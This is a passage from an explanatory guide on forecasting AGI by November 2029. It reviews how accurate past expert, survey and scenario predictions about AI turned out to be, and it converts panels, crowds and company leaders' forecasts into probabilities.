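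In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a database of 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if it gave a range. About a third of the predictions labelled "expert" (21 of 62) put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that the newest predictions looked just like the ones that had failed.

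Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, noticed that their public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016) explains that they had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. As a result, Kurzweil and Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of the predictions by AGI researchers fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people outside AI and futurism. The numbers are small, but the people who had chosen to work on AGI were the most optimistic.

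### How much the failures count against new forecasts

Muehlhauser's reading of this history is that AI researchers have not always promised human-level machines in twenty years. He found that broad optimism about human-level AI was mostly confined to the years from 1956 to about 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that did one narrow job such as configuring orders for computers, and researchers who remembered the 1960s warned against overselling them. A search for predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found three. So the record contains about one big episode of failed optimism, and the predictions within it were far from independent.

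The database is narrow too. Of 65 predictions by individuals that Muehlhauser classified, 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. He therefore advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the dates.

AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion about most of the usual reasons to distrust these predictions. Because the predictions span a century or so, many must be wrong by decades, but the middle of the distribution could still be informative. AI Impacts accepts that the predictions tend to be too early. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, which it thinks could make their median date around two decades earlier. Short-term predictions are also more likely to be published, which could add up to another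 decade of bias.

Altman's profession inclines him to optimism and he made his prediction in public, so both biases apply to him. Adding twenty or thirty years to his date would be too crude, because AI Impacts estimated these biases in 2015, when typical predictions put AGI decades away. The bias in a five-year forecast may be much smaller.

Past failures are also limited evidence because, until something happens, every prediction of it whose date has passed has failed, whether the event is a century or a week away. In 1996, all the expired predictions of a computer chess champion had failed, and Deep Blue won the following year. A long run of failed predictions lowers the probability of the event happening in any given year, but much less than a run of failed attempts lowers the probability of success at something other people regularly achieve.

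The early optimists' mistake was partly avoidable, though. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a critique of the AI methods of the day for RAND. Muehlhauser considers it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons, and he found that AI researchers had barely answered it. To avoid repeating their mistake, a forecaster can look for the best critique of current methods and check whether anyone has answered it.

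### Experts who expected too little

Experts have also dismissed technologies that went on to succeed. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get "any significant market share", and suggested that Apple might get 2% or 3% of the mobile phone market. By 2015 Apple was selling more than one in ten of the world's phones. Luu uses Ballmer's remark to show that well-informed people can be badly wrong.

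Ballmer was wrong about whether a product would sell. Other experts accepted that a technology worked but denied that it would matter much, which is closer to Altman's social claim. In 1995 the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who had used computer networks for years, wrote in Newsweek that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" and that no network would change how government works. He pointed out that his local shopping mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. This was a fair description of 1995, when connections were slow and there was no trusted way to pay online, but those obstacles soon disappeared.

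In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted in the magazine Red Herring that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Unlike most people who predict a small effect, he gave both a date and a comparison. By 2005 about two-thirds of American adults were online, and companies such as Google, Amazon and eBay had built large businesses that couldn't exist without the internet.

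Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained in 1963 why predictions can be too timid. Muehlhauser quotes his argument that people extend the past in a straight line, while science and technology tend to grow exponentially. Shannon wrote that people also can't foresee sudden new inventions, so they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane.

These cases show that experts can expect too little, but not how often they do, because the cases were chosen for the experts' mistakes. Online lists of famous bad predictions have the same problem. Quartz, for example, presents 20 failed predictions and concludes that experts characteristically go wrong by assuming that present limits are permanent. To support that conclusion, Quartz would have to show that experts whose predictions came true had reasoned differently. Many of them probably also assumed, correctly, that present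 limits would last.

A list of failures can't supply a base rate either, because it leaves out the predictions that came true. If experts made 1,000 confident predictions and 90% came true, the 100 failures would still fill five lists of 20. Forecasters can also build a reputation by publicizing only their successes. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise.

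Famous predictions are often misquoted. Quartz includes the remark that there is a world market for "maybe five computers", attributed to Thomas Watson of IBM in 1943, but concedes that the exact quotation is disputed. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to doubt the article, which called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated what a Stanford robot could do. Nobody can now be sure what Minsky told the reporter, so a careful forecaster would leave the quotation out of the record and use his 1967 statement, which he published himself.

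### Do people overestimate the short run?

According to a popular saying, usually credited to the futurist Roy Amara, people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Altman's forecast is similar, since he expects little change at first and a great deal later. If the saying were reliable, it would be a reason to raise the probability of little social change by 2029.

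Forecasts that have been graded give the saying little support. Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come sooner than forecasters predicted as later. Kahn and Wiener, looking 33 years ahead, expected far too much, whereas the saying implies that long-range forecasts should be too modest. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, made twenty years in advance, also did considerably worse than his predictions for 2009, mostly because he had expected too much progress in areas such as virtual reality.

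A stronger argument in its favour is that these studies grade only the predictions people made, so they leave out developments that nobody predicted. If Kahn and Wiener had left an important technology off their list, Albright's judges would not have marked that as an error. Underestimating the long run may consist largely of such omissions, as Shannon suggested with his example of trains and aeroplanes.

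The saying also doesn't specify when the short run ends and the long run begins. If AI has changed society little by 2029, a believer can say that the short run isn't over, and if it has changed society a lot, that the long run came early. Anyone who wants to use the saying has to set that date in advance. Until someone tests it that way, it shouldn't change the probability of the November 2024 forecast.

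### Error bars from past data

Grading old predictions gives a success rate for events that either happen or don't. A forecast of a quantity, such as a price or an unemployment rate, needs a range, and a forecaster can use past data to decide how wide to make it. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond set out a method for this in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), using the costs of 53 technologies.

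Researchers picked a past year, fitted a trend to the years before it, extended the trend and compared the result with what happened. They repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave them a set of errors for forecasts one year ahead, another for two years ahead, and so on. The spread of the errors at each distance shows how wide the range on a new forecast should be at that distance.

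In the simplest version of their model, a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year, plus or minus a random shock. The typical size of the error is then

error = K × √(h + h²/m)

where h is the number of years ahead, m is the number of years of data behind the trend, and K is the typical size of a yearly shock. (Costs and errors are in logarithms, so that equal steps are equal percentage changes.) The first term under the root, h, reflects shocks that have yet to happen and that pile up over time. The second, h²/m, reflects the risk that the forecaster has misjudged the trend itself, a mistake that grows with every year she extends it. With five years of data, the typical error is nearly three times as large five years ahead as one year ahead, and five times as large ten years ahead. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows one year's shock to carry over into the next, which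 widens the ranges further.

The same approach works for the question about unemployment in November 2029. A forecaster could start with the US rate at the end of 1953, use only the data available then to predict the rate five years later, and record the error. Repeating this for every year up to 2019 gives 67 errors. If she drops the highest tenth and the lowest tenth, adding the rest to her current forecast gives an 80% credible interval, a range that she believes has an 80% chance of containing the true value. She can also try different forecasting rules, such as extending the recent trend or assuming no change, and keep the one with the smallest errors.

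The 67 errors contain less information than they seem to, because forecasts that start in neighbouring years mostly cover the same events. The data include only 14 separate five-year periods, and none of them included AGI. The interval is therefore suitable for an ordinary future but probably too narrow for one in which AGI arrives.

The method often can't be used for AI capability itself. A three-year-old benchmark has no record of five-year forecast errors, so nobody knows from experience how far off a five-year extrapolation of its trend is likely to be.

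### From reference classes to a starting probability

Suppose a forecaster in November 2024 wanted a starting probability for AGI within five years, before considering anything specific to current AI. She could draw at least three reference classes from the studies above.

| Reference class | Record | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Dated predictions of human-level AI (Armstrong and Sotala) | 0 of 15 expired predictions came true | 6% |
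| All of Kahn and Wiener's innovations (Muehlhauser) | about 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Their innovations in computers and communication (Albright) | about 80% | 80% |

The first class has no successes, but if she started with a probability of zero, no evidence could ever change her mind. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This gives 1 in 17, or 6%.

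The answers range from 6% to 80%, and each class has some merit. The first covers the right technology, but its 15 predictions came from a small group and had to fail as long as AGI hadn't arrived, as the chess example shows. The third covers the right industry, but it includes innovations already under way in 1967, such as the spread of computers through business.

Kahn and Wiener also allowed 33 years for everything on their list, whereas Altman allowed five. If the successful innovations had arrived at a constant rate, a 45% chance over 33 years would become about 9% over five (1 − 0.55^(5/33)), and 80% would become about 22%. This adjustment is rough, because a nearly finished technology will arrive sooner than a constant rate implies, but it makes the classes far more comparable. The three estimates become 6%, 9% and 22%, which average about 12%. A forecaster who went much above 12%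 in November 2024 needed specific evidence about AI, which may well have existed.

The chance of little social change given AGI is harder to estimate from the record, because nobody has observed a society with AGI. One possible reference class is Wise's sample of predictions about the effects of technology. Fewer than half of all the predictions in the sample came true, and those about effects did worse than those about technologies, which suggests starting at perhaps 40%. However, Wise's predictors mostly weren't forecasting outcomes like those covered by the six questions. Another possible class is ordinary five-year periods. If each of the four social thresholds has a 5% chance of being crossed, as assumed earlier, the chance that none is crossed is about 81%. But that figure describes a world in which nothing unusual happens, so using it for a world with AGI assumes most of what Altman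 set out to predict.

A forecaster with many reference classes to choose from can easily pick one because it gives the answer she wants. To prevent this, she should list her classes and their weights before she looks up their success rates. She should then publish the result for each class along with the average, so that readers who prefer a different class can see how much it changes the forecast.

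## Check how accurate recent forecasts of AI have been

Most predictions in those reference classes are decades old, and few came with a probability. Since 2016, researchers have also collected numerical forecasts about modern AI, and the target dates for several sets have passed. These forecasts were made one to about six years ahead, so they resemble Altman's five-year forecast more than Kahn and Wiener's list does.

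### Milestones forecast in 2016

In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, machine learning researchers forecast when AI could do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. For each task, they estimated the number of years until there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to.

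Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked the researchers' forecasts in early 2023 and judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks. The forecasts had implied about 9. They would have been less accurate if the researchers had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long.

The forecasters were less successful at predicting which tasks AI would do. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. They gave it a 90% chance of winning at the video game Angry Birds within six years, but it did not. They gave it a 50% chance of writing good Python code within ten years, and it took about six.

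The Brier score measures a forecaster's accuracy by averaging the squared differences between their probabilities and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Someone who gave all 32 tasks a 31% chance, the share that AI turned out to achieve, would have scored the same.

That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could have known the share in advance and Rethink Priorities rounded the researchers' probabilities in a way that worsened their score. The researchers did know something about the order in which AI would master the tasks, since assigning their forecasts to tasks at random would give a score of about 0.27 on average. But the score also depends on contestable verdicts. After a reader objected, Rethink Priorities changed two of them, which raised the score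 from 0.19 to 0.21.

The 2022 edition of the survey suggests that the 2016 result was partly luck. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* calls the accuracy of the 2016 forecasts "mind-boggling" but finds them less convincing because of the later survey. As a reader of the Rethink Priorities post explained, researchers in 2022 still placed several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached within months and at least one that AI had already reached. If researchers sometimes don't know what existing systems can do, correctly forecasting a total six years ahead is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems.

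### Large underestimates in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, and domain experts, chosen for their knowledge of a subject. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

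Four of the resolved questions were about AI capability. Three were about performance on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was whether AI would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

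| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold level | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. How serious their error was depends on how closely the four outcomes were connected. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities implied a joint chance of about 1 in 32,000. But the same improvement in large language models lay behind all four, so the superforecasters' misses were closer to one serious error than to four. If a system good enough for the olympiad was sure to reach the other three scores too, the joint chance was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43.

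An earlier experiment had a similar result. Sarma and colleagues recount that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023, and that both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress. Superforecasters at Hypermind, a prediction company, were furthest off. The crowd on Metaculus and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated and predicted the progress roughly correctly.

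Across all 38 tournament questions, however, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but even the median did not outperform extending the trend.

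The result means that even an expert should have a specific reason for departing from the trend. It doesn't show that extending a trend is the best way to forecast AI because, as the institute explains, many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

### Close medians for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, opened a survey on 30 November 2024, less than four weeks after Altman's podcast interview. In it, 421 people gave forecasts for the end of 2025. Most were followers of AI Digest, and 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did.

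Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped analyse the results. The last column of this table, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, divides the median respondent's expected gain by the actual gain.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
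| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the AI system starts with, and 1 is a solution by human experts.)

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI also described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close, but that was before the recorded result was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%. The forecast was off by nearly 13 points from the corrected result. Respondents did worst on Cybench. Epoch AI suspects, based on the few dozen who explained their answers, that respondents didn't extend the existing trend and wrongly expected companies to hide high scores on a hacking test.

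Many respondents also had less progress left to predict than the table suggests. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) notes that OpenAI announced a new model, o3, while the survey was open. o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement. Measured from o3's score, the median forecast gain on SWE-bench Verified was nearly twice the actual gain.

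Respondents to the same survey also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. A fourth question, about persuasion, became void because OpenAI dropped the category.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review, found mostly overestimates of AI capability in public predictions about 2025, whereas the tournament's participants underestimated it. The review acknowledges a bias towards exciting predictions, like the one AI Impacts described. Surveys reduce this bias by also asking people with unremarkable expectations.

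### A scenario that ran fast

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that the quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development predicted to take 12 months would take about 18.

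The scenario's accuracy varied widely between measures. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, while the scenario predicted June. Its annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

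How accurate the scenario looks also depends on the method of averaging. The project averaged within categories first, which gave overall figures between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, mainly because seven of them concern computing power, where events mostly kept up with the scenario. The project had a sensible reason for its choice, since it considers computing power less informative than capability.

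The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the pace to between 70% and 90%, and uses 75% for its own calculations. The revision doesn't prove that progress sped up, because the project also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had lagged badly. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives separate evidence of a speed-up in one area, reporting that AI systems that write software had improved faster than the project expected over the previous three to five months.

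A pace multiplier helps compare a scenario with events, but it can't show whether forecasters were calibrated unless each prediction came with a probability.

### The forecasts for 2026

AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The questions cover the whole year, so there can't be final results yet. For now, the best substitute is the predictions and interim scores that some forecasters have published themselves.

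Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey for 2025 and now works at METR, which tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, was just under five hours. Cotra predicted that this record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours.

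Within two months she considered her median much too low. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she explains that METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months after the record-holder. The estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Cotra also relied on the individual results, in which the model solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time.

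Cotra had also made forecasts about ten other tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of doing each of five easier ones by December and a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) gives her scores as of 13 August. Of the easier tasks, AI systems had clearly managed two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad, and probably a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder tasks, they had arguably produced publishable mathematics, though perhaps not a publishable paper. They were nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

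She concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But her probabilities implied that AI would complete four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and the final count could easily be close to that. Her forecasts for the year may therefore turn out to be well calibrated even if she was too cautious about the dates. She also warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI, and that she had two AI models help with the scoring.

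In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists for a comparable forecast of how long METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate would be by December. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. That is roughly the average rate from 2019 to 2025, although the AI Futures Project had noted that models were continuing a faster trend that began in 2024. METR published a new result for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open, so the last panelists to answer could use evidence that the first ones lacked.

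The panel's longer forecast is even more cautious. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2028. If the experts are right in both forecasts, progress will slow sharply after this year. The superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts here, although they were more pessimistic about AI in the 2022 tournament. Their earlier caution may have reflected what they knew about AI then rather than a lasting habit.

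### Revenue, public concern and clean energy

AI Digest's respondents were much less accurate about events outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. That figure relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by about 3.4. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains roughly two-fifths of the shortfall. Respondents also underestimated how fast the companies would grow.

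But they overestimated public concern. On Gallup's question about the country's most important problem, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology. The result was 0.625%. The figure had been around 0.4% in late 2024, so the expected rise was at least six times the actual one. Some of those who gave the highest forecasts had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

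Cotra and the AI Futures Project erred in much the same way. Planned Obsolescence reports that Cotra predicted $17 billion in revenue and somewhat overestimated public concern. The AI Futures Project says its biggest predictive error in *AI 2027* was about how prominent AI would be to the public, though it suspects that the polling question partly explains the error, because AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. The scenario also wrongly predicted that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group has seen no sign of this.

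These agreements are weaker evidence than they look, since all the forecasts were for the same year and often for the same two quantities. If the pattern continues, people will adopt AI faster and worry about it less than forecasters expect. That would make a "no" more likely on the sixth question for November 2029, which is about public concern.

New technologies do not always spread quickly. Participants in the 2022 tournament were far too optimistic about two climate technologies, and the domain experts were further off than the superforecasters. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the median superforecaster predicted that 0.32 million tonnes would be captured a year, and the median expert predicted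 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes, one-sixtieth of the experts' forecast.

### Ranges that were too narrow

A forecaster can get the median wrong without being overconfident, as long as her range was wide enough to include the truth. In November 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers of his website to answer 30 questions about 2027 and 2030, mostly by giving a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer (Carlini 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*).

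The answers aren't known yet, but Carlini could already see that many of the ranges must be wrong. One question asked what share of contestants the best AI system would beat in a programming competition. Respondents said they were 90% sure of their ranges, but the ranges were so narrow and so different that at least half of them will be wrong whatever the result. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected rapid progress and among people who expected very little.

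His respondents were volunteers filling in a form on a website, and they may not have thought hard about the 30 ranges. But they could have answered "0% to 100%", and a forecaster who tries harder can easily make the same mistake.

One way to correct her range is to compare it with other people's. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in LEAP experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half from disagreement between experts. If she has no good reason to trust her own view over theirs, she should allow for both. That makes her range about 1.4 times as wide, if the variation is measured as a variance.

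### Is capability easier to forecast than social change?

The 2025 results seem to suggest that benchmark scores are easier to forecast than real-world effects. The median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but wrong by a factor of two or three on revenue and public concern. However, large errors are less likely on benchmarks, because a score that starts at 55% can't exceed 100%, whereas revenue has no such limit. Epoch AI also thinks respondents had better data on benchmarks than on real-world effects. If so, better records of those effects could narrow the gap.

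The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that makes about ten predictions a year and grades them itself, doesn't show the same gap. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. An analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, with half credit for partly right ones, gives 75% for industry, which includes adoption and products, 63% for research, and 38% each for investment and geopolitics.

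Those percentages rest on 10 predictions about industry, 16 about research, and only four each about investment and geopolitics, so one more correct prediction in either of the last two categories would have raised its score by 25 percentage points. The pattern in the misses is more informative, since most were wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2018, for example, the report predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but that didn't happen until about 2022. A forecast with a fixed deadline, like Altman's, can fail in the same way.

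The tournament adds to the doubt, because its participants found AI capability hard to forecast in 2022. The best evidence that social effects are harder to forecast remains Wise's study of predictions from 1890 to 1940. None of the recent sets has tested forecasts of the outcomes that matter most for the social claim, such as a large change in unemployment or economic growth caused by AI. The tournament's next group of questions includes labour force participation in rich countries, but it resolves in 2030, too late to help with forecasts for November 2029.

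### Using the record

No group here has erred in the same direction for long. Cotra overestimated AI's performance on most benchmarks in 2025 and underestimated AI in early 2026. The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025, and then progress in programming was faster than it expected. Adding a fixed number of years to these forecasts, or subtracting one, would therefore have made them more accurate in one year and less accurate in the next.

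Short-run accuracy has not been a good guide to whose long-run views are best either. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. The group's accuracy on benchmarks therefore supports 2030 no more than later dates, although the AI Futures Project notes that a naive reading would suggest the world is on course for such machines in 2030. The tournament's organisers likewise found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk.

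Organisers tend to pick benchmarks on which AI has recently improved and still has room to improve, so people who expect fast progress have an advantage. Few would include a benchmark on which every system had been stuck for years, even though it would favour people who expect slow progress. The accuracy of forecasts for 2025 is therefore a poor guide to how well the same people would predict the harder parts of AGI, such as running a long project without supervision.

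For the capability claim, a forecaster can start from the measured trend, compare it with the median forecast of several groups, and make her range wider than feels natural. For revenue and public concern, informed people were wrong by factors of two and three after only one year. Unless she has better evidence than they did, her range for 2029 should extend at least that far above and below her best guess.

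## Estimate the chance of AGI by November 2029

By late November 2026, three of the five years in Altman's window remain. Expert panels, forecasting crowds, company leaders, measured trends and detailed models all offer evidence on whether AGI will arrive in that time, but they use different definitions and dates, so a forecaster has to convert them to the same question before comparing them. Two of the six questions for November 2029 serve as the targets. The strict one uses LEAP's definition and tests a system in 30 occupations, and the loose one uses Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI.

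### Expert panels

LEAP's panelists forecast the strict definition directly. The median expert gives an 80% chance of agreement by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if agreement does come by then, the chance of it coming by 2039 is 25%, by 2050 is 50% and by 2065 is 75%. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%.

How much of that 20% falls before November 2029 depends on the shape of the curve. If the chance is the same in every year from 2026 to 2039, about 5% falls before November 2029. A lognormal curve (a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time) drawn through the 2039 and 2050 dates puts only about 1% there.

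A median can also hide a minority who expect AGI soon. If a tenth of the panel gave AGI by 2029 a 50% chance and everyone else gave it 1%, the median would be 1% but the average would be about 6%.

The 2022 forecasting tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. That deadline is almost the same as Altman's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. They answered before ChatGPT came out, and both groups underestimated AI on the four capability questions that have resolved.

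The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and 50% by 2047. A straight line between those points reaches 16% by November 2029. The period covered by the first 10% is almost over and no such machine exists, so about 6 of the remaining 90 percentage points fall before November 2029, which gives a chance of 6% to 7% for the next three years. The survey's definition includes physical tasks, so a system could meet LEAP's definition before the survey's.

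All these figures are probably too low. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a newer AI Impacts survey of more than 1,000 respondents, from December 2024. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, although nobody has formally validated the proof.

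Progress is already ahead of LEAP's short-term forecast. Before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, close to the 3.4 hours that the median expert expected by December.

One way to correct for this is to speed up the panels' timelines. The experts' forecast implied that time horizons would double about every seven months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's newest estimate is 3.6 months, so AI has been improving about twice as fast on this measure. If everything else that AGI requires also arrived twice as fast, the forecaster would read the panels' curves seven years ahead instead of three and a half. The two curves then give 6% and 10%, so 8% is a fair single figure for the panels.

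That correction may be too large, because software is one of the areas where AI improves fastest, or too small, because it keeps the panel's assumption of a steady pace.

### Crowds and company leaders

In late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median date of August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. A median gives only the date with even odds, so finding the chance by November 2029 takes another assumption. The simplest is that the chance stays constant over time, which gives

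P = 1 − 0.5^(t/m)

where t is the time from July 2026 to November 2029 and m is the time from July 2026 to the median date. The result is about 67% for the easier question and 31% for the harder one.

Metaculus's easier question uses the loose target, but its harder question only roughly matches the strict one. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting website needs criteria people can check, which makes the target narrower and probably makes its dates earlier than those in expert surveys. But the harder question also includes robotics, which the strict definition leaves out.

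The heads of AI companies expect AGI sooner. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said it could arrive in two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* compares this with his earlier estimates of five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to derive general relativity. Few professionals could do that, so a system could meet LEAP's definition but not his.

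Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. That range ends in January 2028, so his forecast has not failed yet.

These men know about unreleased systems, but they also have companies to promote. Hassabis has acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, when investors had good reason to care how fast its models were improving. But the incentives don't all favour early dates and dramatic language. Altman's critics accuse him of playing AGI down.

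When forecasters have a stake in the answer, there is reason to check their records, and Todd has done this for the past 18 months. He found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters, AI experts and the public all underestimated progress. His rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted would take six months took six to eighteen. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he was partly judging his own side of the debate.

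If AGI also takes one to three times as long as Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, it would arrive between October 2028 and October 2035. About 16% of that period falls before the end of November 2029. The rule may not hold for longer forecasts, since a three-year forecast can go wrong in many more ways than a six-month one.

### Extending the measured trends

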